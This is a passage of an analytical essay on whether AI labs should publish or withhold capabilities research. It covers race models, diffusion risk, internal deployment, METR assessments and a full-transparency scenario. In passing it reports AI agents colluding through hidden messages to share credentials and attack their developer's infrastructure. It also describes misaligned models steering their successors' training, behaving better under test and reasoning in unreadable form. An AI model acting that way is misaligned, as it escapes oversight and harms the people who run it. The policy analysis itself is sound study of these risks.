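Halting publication also created a new clue. According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project, though the missing papers didn't prove that a bomb was possible. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. It isn't clear that his letter made the difference, because Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American projects soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*.

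An AI lab that stopped publishing on one promising subject could give itself away in the same way. It would reveal less if it already kept most of its research private for commercial reasons, or if it had never published on the subject. AI companies also already know that their competitors are trying to build more capable systems, whereas Flerov had to convince his government that anyone was trying to build an atomic bomb.

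Restraint would also be harder in AI than it was in the fission case. Szilard needed only a few laboratories to cooperate, and most of their leaders feared the same enemy, but he still failed for more than a year. AI companies compete for customers and hire each other's researchers. The physicists were also measuring facts of nature that had no substitute, such as whether carbon absorbed too many neutrons for a graphite reactor to work. AI developers can often reach the same capability by another method, so withholding one technique may delay them less.

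## How shared knowledge changes the risk of unaligned AGI

Getting a training method four months early helps a follower but isn't dangerous in itself, so the case against publishing also depends on its third premise, that faster or more numerous followers make unaligned AGI more likely. Publication could raise the risk by bringing AGI forward, which leaves less time for alignment research. It could also let more developers build AGI, or shrink the lead that a careful developer needs to make its system safe before another developer catches up. A single paper might have only some of these effects. For example, if only the second-best laboratory can use a method, publishing it shrinks the lead without adding a new contender.

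### Less time for alignment research

Lost time does the most harm if, as Soares believes, the bottleneck in alignment research is serial work that extra staff can't speed up. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he gives an invented example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, which 180 people working in parallel could finish in five years. The other 100 person-years are four serial pieces that take 25 years each.

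If AGI is 26 years away, researchers finish just in time. If a laboratory brings AGI forward by two years, the four long pieces will be unfinished when it arrives. Soares calls this a "death sentence", even if the laboratory completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work in exchange.

Soares expects the work of observing how AI systems behave to divide easily, because many people can observe at once. He thinks theoretical work on how minds and goals function is more sequential, and in the worst case has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum thread on speeding up such research, repeats two of Soares's historical examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

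Two years decide the outcome in his example only because he assumed AGI would arrive one year after the research finished. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the research would be late even without the loss. For a smaller change, a rough model is that the alignment work is equally likely to finish at any time from ten years before AGI to ten years after it. Bringing AGI forward by four months then raises the chance that AGI comes first by 4/240, or about 1.7 percentage points.

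Readers of Soares's post questioned the example in other ways. One asked whether building AGI also involves steps that nobody can speed up. If so, a capabilities result brings AGI forward only if it completes one of those steps, though the reader guessed that Soares thinks few of them remain. Another thought that a less rigorous approach to alignment might be good enough for AI at about the human level, and that this AI could then help researchers align stronger systems.

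Better tools might also let researchers divide some work that they now have to do in sequence. Epoch AI argues that a field's ability to divide and coordinate work limits how much research effort it can use at once, and gives teams of AI agents as an example of a tool that raises this limit. But capabilities researchers can use the same agents, so this doesn't clearly give alignment researchers more time.

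Bostrom agrees that faster progress would probably make it harder to solve the alignment problem in time. He expects safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would help capabilities research more than safety research. But faster progress would also bring advanced AI sooner, which might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war. He considers the overall effect of speed uncertain, and fairly weak because a little more openness would change the pace of progress only modestly.

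Another reason to expect a single paper to have a weak effect is that the leader already has the method, so publishing it doesn't directly bring the leader's AGI closer. If the leader would be first anyway, publishing changes the date of the first AGI only if followers publish improvements that the leader can use, as Google's rivals did with the transformer, or if their progress makes the leader hurry.

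### More developers within reach

When everyone has the same algorithms, more developers can build AI close to the state of the art. Bostrom argues that a large enough group of them will include at least one that is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of *N* developers would do so with probability *p*, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

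If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of building unaligned AGI, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. The second developer adds nine percentage points, while an eleventh would add only 3.5. Publishing research that lets another developer build AGI therefore adds the most risk when very few can already do so.

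The risk also depends on how careful the newcomers are. If five careful developers each have a 2 percent chance of building unaligned AGI, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent. Adding five more like them would raise it to about 18 percent, but adding a single developer with a 50 percent chance would raise it to about 55 percent.

Developers' choices won't be independent, because they read the same safety research, face some of the same laws and watch each other. If they all made the same choice, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one. The middle column below shows a less extreme case, in which there is a 50 percent chance of a clear warning. If the warning comes, everyone becomes cautious and each developer has a 2 percent chance of going ahead. If it doesn't, each has an 18 percent chance.

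| Developers able to build AGI | Independent choices | Partly correlated choices | Identical choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 10% |

Correlation of this kind lowers the overall risk, but competition could raise it. If having nine rivals made each developer a little more reckless, so that *p* rose from 10 to 15 percent, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers builds unaligned AGI would be 80 percent.

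All these figures are higher than the risk of unaligned AGI itself, because some careless developers would fail to build AGI at all, and others might still build aligned AGI if alignment turns out to be easy. Keeping a method private may only delay the newcomers. If the number of developers grows from five to ten two years later than it otherwise would have, the world is safer afterwards only if safeguards or laws have improved in the meantime.

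### A smaller lead

Bostrom thinks the effect on competition matters more than the effect on speed. He imagines that designing, installing and testing the controls on an AI takes six months of extra work once the rest of the system is ready. A leader that is eight months ahead can do this work and still finish two months before anyone else. A leader that is one month ahead can't, because a less careful competitor will overtake it five months before the controls are ready. (Bostrom gives only the six months, and the two leads are illustrations.)

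Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and publishes a method that speeds up its closest follower by three months. Its lead falls to five months, which is too short for the control work. The same paper would do no harm if the leader were 12 months ahead, or if it were four months ahead and already had too little time. A real leader doesn't know how long the control work will take, so it can't tell which situation it is in, and losing even one month might leave it with too little time.

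Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom considers a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If a follower's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a leader that accepted this slowdown would need a lead of about 20 months to stay ahead. The slowdown might be temporary if researchers find controls that reduce performance less, or if the leader uses its position to arrange an agreement with the other developers.

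This reasoning assumes that some of the control work has to wait until the AI exists. If developers could do all of it in advance, a small lead would be enough. The reasoning also assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety. A longer lead doesn't make a careless leader safer, and secrecy then mainly protects its profits.

The effect also depends on when the leader publishes. Bostrom points out that if dangerous AI is still far off, a method published today would probably have spread before it arrives anyway, so publishing wouldn't make the final stage of the race any closer. A project could therefore publish at first and become secretive later. This was easier to recommend in 2017 than it is now, when followers are only a few months behind the leading models and some people in the field expect AGI within a few years.

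### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to be first. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

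A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions gains a team one point, which is a lot if μ is 1 but less if μ is 5. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

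The link between a leader's margin and its safety is clearest when every team knows all the capabilities. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team prefers to win if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't safely go above that level:

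*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If publication cut the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent. With enmity at 0.5, the same cut in the lead would raise the chance from 40 to 80 percent.

The next table applies the model's formulas to two and five teams with enmity at 0.5, and shows the average chance of disaster.

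| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is the middle row, where at μ = 5 the risk is lower with five teams than with two. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

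In the model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. For teams that know their own capability, the effect of also knowing everyone else's depends on μ. It makes them safer at μ = 1 and more dangerous at μ = 5. The model therefore gives only mixed support for hiding a laboratory's benchmark scores.

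Publishing a method is different from revealing a capability level. In the model, publishing a method would probably add teams and make their capabilities more equal, which amounts to lowering μ. Lowering μ never makes the outcome safer, whatever the teams know. If its assumptions hold, the model therefore supports the third premise fairly well.

One of those assumptions is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. This fits human extinction. If a disaster hurt only the team that caused it, losing the race would be less frightening and teams would have less reason to cut corners. Another assumption is that teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which had human participants, fits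 the idea that losing ground makes developers careless, though players in an experiment have much less to lose than a company does.

### Trust and transparency

Developers may also want to slow down together. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and tries to explain the difficulty.

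In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing the frontier, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

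Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the probability that they do falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

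Faster news that a firm has stopped can make firms less willing to stop, unless the news is fast enough. In one illustrative example, each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and the danger is so great that even this small chance can make stopping worth the gamble. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can both stop at once. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than 0.6 units, a firm is willing to stop first because its rival will follow quickly.

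In issue 468 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark concludes that a slowdown would need ways for companies to share information about their AI development and check what others share. He compares this to nuclear arms control. Companies would need to see whether a rival has stopped, and an inspector could confirm that without revealing how either company trains its models. His argument therefore supports openness about what companies are doing but gives no reason to publish their methods.

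Armstrong and colleagues found that information often makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that information usually helps if it arrives quickly. The results differ mainly because of what developers can do with the information. Teams in Armstrong's model can use it only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward a rival's restraint by stopping too.

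*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed that neither firm can change, much like the sequential work in Soares's example, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, self-interest can lead them to go no faster than safety research, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and a firm can't bring about the better one alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to deter it from slowing down.

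Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals can see a firm's new models only after their release, a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can hold development to the pace of safety research only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

This second model also complicates Bostrom's point about leads. In the model, a leader that chooses restraint pauses or slows down until the follower catches up, and it is less willing to do so if the follower is slow. Publishing a method would help the follower catch up, so it might make mutual restraint easier between two firms. That benefit would be harder to get with many firms, some of them careless. Both papers also assume that firms know how great the danger is, but real developers disagree widely about that.

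### If only a few firms can afford AGI

If AGI requires a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars, few readers of a paper could use its method to build AGI. That cost limits the number of developers, but it does much less to preserve one developer's lead over another. Once everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom expects the remaining differences to come mainly from computation and data. Two companies with similar data centres would then be nearly level, and neither could spend six months on extra control work without being overtaken.

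The number of developers who can afford to build AGI depends on how much a new insight lowers the price. Suppose AGI would cost $100 billion with known methods and only three developers could afford it. An insight that lowers the price to $30 billion might let in three more. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so rises from 27 to 47 percent. Governments would still have only six developers to watch, and could do so by tracking their chips and electricity use.

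If an insight lowered the price of building AGI to $10 million, perhaps 300 groups would have the money and skill to do it. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance of going ahead carelessly, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would. A delay of even a few months might then be the only time governments had to prepare, so publishing the method would be very hard to defend.

Small groups also gain more from shared ideas than large ones. Bostrom illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, AGI requires five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in a given period, while a group of ten has a 65 percent chance. If they have to find all five, the group has about a 12 percent chance of success and the lone researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If others have already published four of the ideas, the group's chance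 rises to 65 percent and the lone researcher's to 10 percent.

It is most plausible that the final step to AGI will be cheap if someone else has already paid for the expensive steps. A group that starts from an open-weight model doesn't need to pay for pre-training, only for what comes afterwards. The reasoning methods that followed o1 were partly an example of this, since several outside groups applied them to open-weight models they hadn't trained. Those methods didn't produce AGI, but they show that the cost of building a whole system can be a poor guide to who can use the next improvement.

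A laboratory may not know which kind of insight it has. For example, a laboratory that tested the transformer only in small experiments would probably have undervalued it. Other methods may seem to need a huge cluster only because nobody has tried them on a small one.

### Whether many AIs would check one another

Some people hope that openness will make AI safer by preventing any one system from getting far ahead, so that if an AI escaped control, others of similar ability could contain it. Bostrom finds this hope "quite problematic" because having many AIs doesn't ensure that any of them act in people's interests. He compares people in this situation to the other human-like species that once shared the planet with modern humans, and that gained little from modern humans competing with each other.

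Openness could also undermine the protection by making the AIs more alike. If ten AIs each had an independent 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten had one would be one in ten billion. If all ten used the same published design, and any serious flaw came from that design, the chance would be 10 percent. Similarity between systems therefore makes it more likely that every safeguard fails at once, even though correlation between developers' decisions makes it less likely that at least one developer is careless.

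AIs might also work together. Clark describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI found a place to leave each other messages and used it to share credentials and techniques while attacking the company's own infrastructure. These agents belonged to one developer, so the case is weak evidence about rival systems with different goals, but it does show that AIs in a group won't necessarily restrain each other.

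Bostrom can imagine conditions that would justify the hope. The AIs would need different goals, none of them could be strong enough to take over alone or with allies, and a state would have to be powerful enough to enforce the law among them. They might then compete to serve people, as companies do. But he doubts that such a balance would last, and he adds that if a variety of AIs did help, a single developer could build them and keep their abilities evenly matched. However, AIs built by one developer would be more likely to have the same flaws.

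### The costs of delay

Slower AI progress delays AI's benefits, even if it lowers the risk of disaster. Bostrom expects faster progress to be good on balance in the near and medium term. He gives the example of automated driving, which might save many of the estimated 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. In the longer term, aligned superintelligence might greatly reduce deaths from all causes. Almost 1 percent of the world's people die each year. In the most optimistic case, superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, so that many people would die for each year it was delayed.

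Someone who counts only the lives of existing people could therefore accept a year's delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one percentage point. A four-month delay would have to lower it by about a third of a point. In the earlier calculation, four months changed the chance that AGI would arrive before the alignment work was complete by 1.7 points, so this person could accept the delay if at least a fifth of such early arrivals led to extinction. Soares would put that share far higher, while someone who expects alignment to be easy would put it lower and might reject the delay.

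Delaying superintelligence slightly increases the risk from other dangers. If pandemics and wars carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end that danger, every year of waiting would add 0.1 percentage points of risk. For people who care about future generations as much as the present one, a short delay matters very little compared with even a small reduction in the chance of extinction. Bostrom thinks that by this standard, the effect of openness on total existential risk matters much more than how soon the benefits begin.

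These figures are for delaying AGI as a whole. The loss from keeping one method private is usually smaller, because the leader can still sell the model it trained with that method. But customers lose the lower prices and rival products that other developers would have offered.

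## What keeping research private does not prevent

A laboratory that keeps a training method private still uses it and may build unaligned AGI itself. If, for example, the chance of that is 10 percent and other developers together have an independent 20 percent chance, the probability that somebody builds unaligned AGI is 28 percent. If withholding the method lowers the other developers' chance to 15 percent, the total falls to 23.5 percent. Even if secrecy eliminated the risk from other developers, the laboratory's own 10 percent would remain.

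Secrecy could also make the leader more likely to build unaligned AGI. With these numbers, withholding does more harm than good if it raises that chance above about 15 percent. Critics of secrecy think it could have this effect because outsiders would find fewer of the leader's mistakes, and because secret advantages encourage companies to race. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Internal deployment

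A developer usually has a new model for some time before its customers do. Its staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, which is called internal deployment. In April 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned that a company could lose control of a misaligned AI it was using for its own research, and that a small group could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing.

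The first danger comes from letting an AI work on its successors. It may write code, choose training examples and grade another model's answers. If it has a goal its developers didn't intend, it could grade the answers so that the next model learns the same goal. Staff might catch this while they still read most of the code, but they will probably read a smaller share as the AI writes more.

All of this can happen within a single company. Keeping research from competitors would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure in 2026. Publishing it might not have either, because a company that publishes its methods can have the same accident. The risk from internal deployment is therefore a reason to inspect what companies do with their models, and a reason against secrecy only to the extent that secrecy hinders inspection.

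### How a private lead could widen unseen

AI already does a substantial part of the research at one leading laboratory. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is hard to interpret from outside.

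Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do, interview staff and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia* (2026) gives the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share.

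METR's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's researchers also use the models mainly as assistants still. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, some of them thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They could be right about their own work, but a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for the chips to finish an experiment. Anyone who relied on the polls would have greatly overestimated how fast the company was moving.

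At 1.9 times the old pace, a company does in one year what used to take it 23 months. If a follower stayed at the old pace, a lead of four months of progress would grow to almost 15 months in that year. The lead would grow to under eight months at METR's low estimate and to 28 at its high estimate. But followers use AI in their research too, and they can often buy the leader's released models. A follower working at 1.5 times the old pace would fall only about five months further behind. The change in the lead depends partly on how much better the leader's internal models are than the ones it sells. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so we can't tell from the estimate whether Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors.

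Outsiders judge a company mainly by its products. If it kept its best model for its own researchers and went on selling slightly improved versions of an older one, its public test scores would rise steadily while its real lead grew. It might do this because it feared theft, or because it expected news of rapid progress to alarm the government or spur on competitors. AI workers would also make the secret easier to keep, because a company can monitor everything they write and, unlike human engineers, they can't resign and join a competitor.

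Complete secrecy would still be difficult. Investors want to see products before they invest tens of billions of dollars, satellites can photograph data centres, and foreign intelligence services take an interest. An employee might also go to the press. But a data centre running AIs that do research looks much like one that serves customers, and people might dismiss the employee's warning as hype unless it came with documents. A company probably couldn't hide such an acceleration for years, but it could much more easily be several months further ahead than its products suggest.

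Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to have a private lead so that it would have time to work on alignment. But outsiders who can't see a company's lead also can't tell whether the company is using that time for alignment.

### A reason to look for the next secret

Schumpeter argued that companies do more research when they can keep the results to themselves. Economists usually count this in favour of exclusive rights because they want more research. Someone who thinks capabilities research is dangerous should see it as a reason against secrecy.

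The effect could be large in AI because competitors can buy similar chips. If two companies have similar data centres, a better algorithm may be the main way for one of them to sell a better product. Each then has to assume the other is working on something it hasn't announced. The companies may also neglect safety work that would slow their search for better algorithms, although economic models of races give conflicting results on whether less information makes this neglect better or worse.

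Secrecy also slows research by making companies duplicate each other's work. Whether AGI would arrive earlier or later depends on which effect is larger.

### What outsiders can check

A company that says its model is safe usually relies on facts about how it trained the model, for example that it never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning. Outsiders can test the finished model for bad behaviour, but tests can't cover every situation, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Without training records, outsiders have to trust the company about anything the tests don't show.

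METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed, with the companies' cooperation, whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. A METR staff member later described the difficulties. The researchers had to explain in advance how each question related to misalignment, and the companies' lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers. The researchers could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read (all four companies said theirs didn't), but they couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process, which might have revealed problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

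In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, says he thinks safety depends on many people being able to find mistakes. He points to medicine, aviation and engineering, which he says improved because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions. This is a good reason to let more people examine AI systems, but aviation supports his argument only in part. The industry became safer even though aircraft makers keep many of their designs from competitors. Regulators inspect those designs, and investigators publish what went wrong after a crash.

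Alignment researchers outside the companies work mostly with released models, which may be months older than the ones company staff use, and they rarely see a model partway through training. If a new private method causes a new kind of misbehaviour, they can't study it until the company releases a model or tells them about it. They can still use older models to study problems that all language models share, but those models are much less useful for checking whether a remedy works on a new design.

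Companies also control how outsiders may use their models. Konwinski describes a policy at Anthropic that could have secretly made Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. A policy like this can interfere with research unrelated to competition, and because users wouldn't know about it, they might draw false conclusions from their experiments.

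Konwinski, who doesn't call for unconditional openness, proposes a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and donors would give independent scientists leading models and enough chips to study them. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons would help alignment researchers, but if it also published new training methods, Soares's objection would apply to it as much as to a company.

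### Concentration of power

The other danger in Apollo's warning would exist even if alignment were easy. Someone who wants to abuse power today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse or tell others. A small group with a private AGI could have copies of it do much of those people's work. If the group also hid how capable its system was, courts, legislators and voters might learn about it too late to object.

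An AGI that serves such a group isn't unaligned, because it does what its developers intend, so an estimate of the chance of unaligned AGI doesn't include this danger. People who regard permanent rule by a few as nearly as bad as losing control of AI might accept a somewhat higher chance of unaligned AGI to avoid that kind of rule.

Publishing methods would only partly weaken such a group. Other developers would know how to build a similar system, but they would still need the chips, and whoever has the most chips can run the most copies. The public would benefit more from knowing that the system existed, which a company can reveal without publishing its methods.

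### Full research transparency

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends making nearly all AI research public. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, summarised its principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, with buying time first and what the project calls "total research transparency" second.

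All large-scale AI research would take place in special data centres. Companies would still own them, but American and Chinese monitors would keep records of what happened inside. Model weights, some of the training data and a few settings would go into a sealed store that nobody, including the companies' own staff, could look at directly. Code, experimental results and the AIs' chains of thought would go into a second store, and anyone in the world could request material from it. Anything that left a data centre would also go into a public archive.

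A limit of about a megabyte per second on data leaving the research data centres, meant to protect the weights, would hardly slow the spread of ideas. Members of the public could rent chips inside these data centres and run experiments on half-trained models, as company researchers do. Customers would use finished models in separate data centres, which would send out only the models' answers.

The project favors publication mainly because it expects this to improve regulation. Officials who want to understand a new method now have to ask people at the companies they regulate, who have an obvious interest in the answer. Competing companies would make better critics, but they might all oppose a rule that would cost the whole industry money. If the research were public, independent scientists could examine it too.

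In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning while people use it. This would be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests that examine a model before its release. Companies and nonprofits elsewhere notice at once. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, but the two presidents eventually agree to prohibit such AI in both countries.

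The project also expects alignment research to go faster, because many more people could study the newest systems, and it expects companies to stop competing to find secret algorithms. Many researchers value being able to read a model's chain of thought, since it can reveal what the model is planning. But a company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in "neuralese", a form people can't read. Each company therefore has some reason to work on neuralese in case its competitors do, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Under full transparency, a company could see whether others were working on it and would have to share anything it found.

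Another reason to publish is that a company or government could train an AI to be secretly loyal to it, for instance by giving slanted advice during a political crisis. With a public record of every training step, outsiders could trace the source of such behaviour. The project also hopes that shared algorithms would help companies in many countries keep up, so that no single company or state controls all the best AI.

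The project admits that secret projects would get more algorithms than they would under stricter rules, which fits its rough guesses about leaks. It accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It also expects some "safety theater", because a company that has to publish every experiment may avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models misbehave. Leading companies would lose much of their advantage, and the American government would give up part of its lead over China, so the project expects both to resist.

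*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but doubts that the agreement would work. It objects that the plan's only procedure for settling disputes is bargaining backed by each country's ability to destroy the other's AI chips. It also doubts that China would want such an intrusive agreement, since China may not expect to fall behind. And if nearly all economic activity depends on AI in data centres that governments can monitor, the plan could give those governments enormous surveillance powers.

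One of the scenario's writers replied that even a loose agreement would be better than the present situation, and that the plan could still work with stronger privacy rules. But another commenter pointed out that the two governments could adopt the monitoring and drop the protections for everyone else. Publishing research doesn't prevent that by itself, because people could see what the companies were training but would still need courts or elections to stop it.

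### What remains without the agreement

All of this assumes that the agreement is in place. A laboratory that published everything now would lack the two protections the agreement would provide. First, governments would limit how fast developers found new algorithms and steer them towards getting most improvements from larger training runs, so there would be fewer dangerous methods to publish. Second, governments would know where most of the chips were, so someone who read about a dangerous method would struggle to use it secretly on a large scale.

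The argument that publishing would reduce racing is weakened the most. If one laboratory publishes, its competitors can still keep their own methods secret and profit from them. A law requiring every American laboratory to publish would remove secret algorithms as a reason for those laboratories to race each other, but they would still compete for chips, data and customers. Chinese developers could read all the published research without publishing their own, which might make the American government more anxious to stay ahead in other ways.

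Publishing research would still improve regulation somewhat, because any government could use it to write better rules for its own companies. But if a government banned a method after learning from a paper that it was dangerous, foreign developers would have read the same paper, and the government could not stop them from using the method. A confidential report to the regulator would have allowed the same ban without telling foreign developers about the method.

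More alignment researchers could contribute, with or without a treaty, but they most need access to new models and the chips to experiment on them, which a paper does not provide. A company can provide both without telling its competitors how it trained the models. Similarly, an investigator looking for hidden loyalties in a particular model needs a trustworthy record of how the company trained it, which a paper about the general method does not contain.

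Without a treaty, publishing would still spread power, but it would do so by helping more developers build AGI, which opponents of publishing fear. For someone worried mainly about unaligned AGI, the reasons that hold up best without a treaty support opening models and training records to inspection, and give much less support to publishing new training methods.

### The reply from those who favour withholding

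Soares and Bensinger could accept most of these criticisms. They want laboratories to stop capabilities research, and they recommend secrecy for those that won't. If the leader built unaligned AGI in private, they would blame the research rather than the secrecy, and argue that publishing would have given other developers the chance to make the same mistake. To answer this, a critic has to show that publication reduces the risk from the leader by more than it increases the risk from followers.

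A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario argued for much stricter secrecy. The commenter thought controls on data centres would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Under the commenter's proposal, governments would restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make passing it on a serious crime. The United States and China would also place officials in each other's laboratories. The commenter saw the resulting large slowdown in research as most of the benefit.

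Another commenter thought a breakthrough needing so little computation was unlikely, because about 90 percent of past progress in algorithms depended on large amounts of it. That is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, but the evidence covers one family of designs and can't rule out a very different one. One of the scenario's writers objected that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to understand the risks, but was open to the restrictions if they had enough political support.

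Even under strict secrecy, if officials from both countries knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret, and the other would find this hard to detect. The commenter who defended strict secrecy had no solution to this problem. The commenter agreed that the situation would be terrible and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent, but still favoured secrecy because any delay leaves more time for something unexpected to help. On this view, secrecy is worthwhile even though it will almost certainly fail in the end. Someone less pessimistic about alignment would have far less reason to accept its drawbacks.

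Anthropic made a more moderate case in November 2026, when METR published its findings. The company had removed a great deal from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is Soares's argument, applied to the use of AI in research. McCandlish also said that the information was commercially sensitive, and he accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. Since Anthropic would probably have withheld it for commercial reasons anyway, the decision is weak evidence of how much weight the company gives to safety.

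### Disclosure to selected audiences

A company can keep a method from its rivals and still show it to other people. Whether this addresses the critics' concerns depends on what those people are allowed to see. The critics have different questions, and some can be answered without seeing the method.

| Audience | What it has to judge | What it would need to see | Whether it needs the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
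| Auditors | Whether a company's claims about a model are true | Training records, unreleased models, and staff who can speak freely | Often |
| Regulators | How capable internal models are, and how fast they are improving | Test scores, accident reports, and figures on computation and AI-led research | Only when they are deciding whether to restrict it |
| Safety researchers | How models go wrong, and which remedies work | The newest models, earlier versions and chains of thought, with permission to retrain | For some questions |
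| The public | Whether anyone is checking the company properly | The auditors' conclusions, and an account of what the company removed | No |

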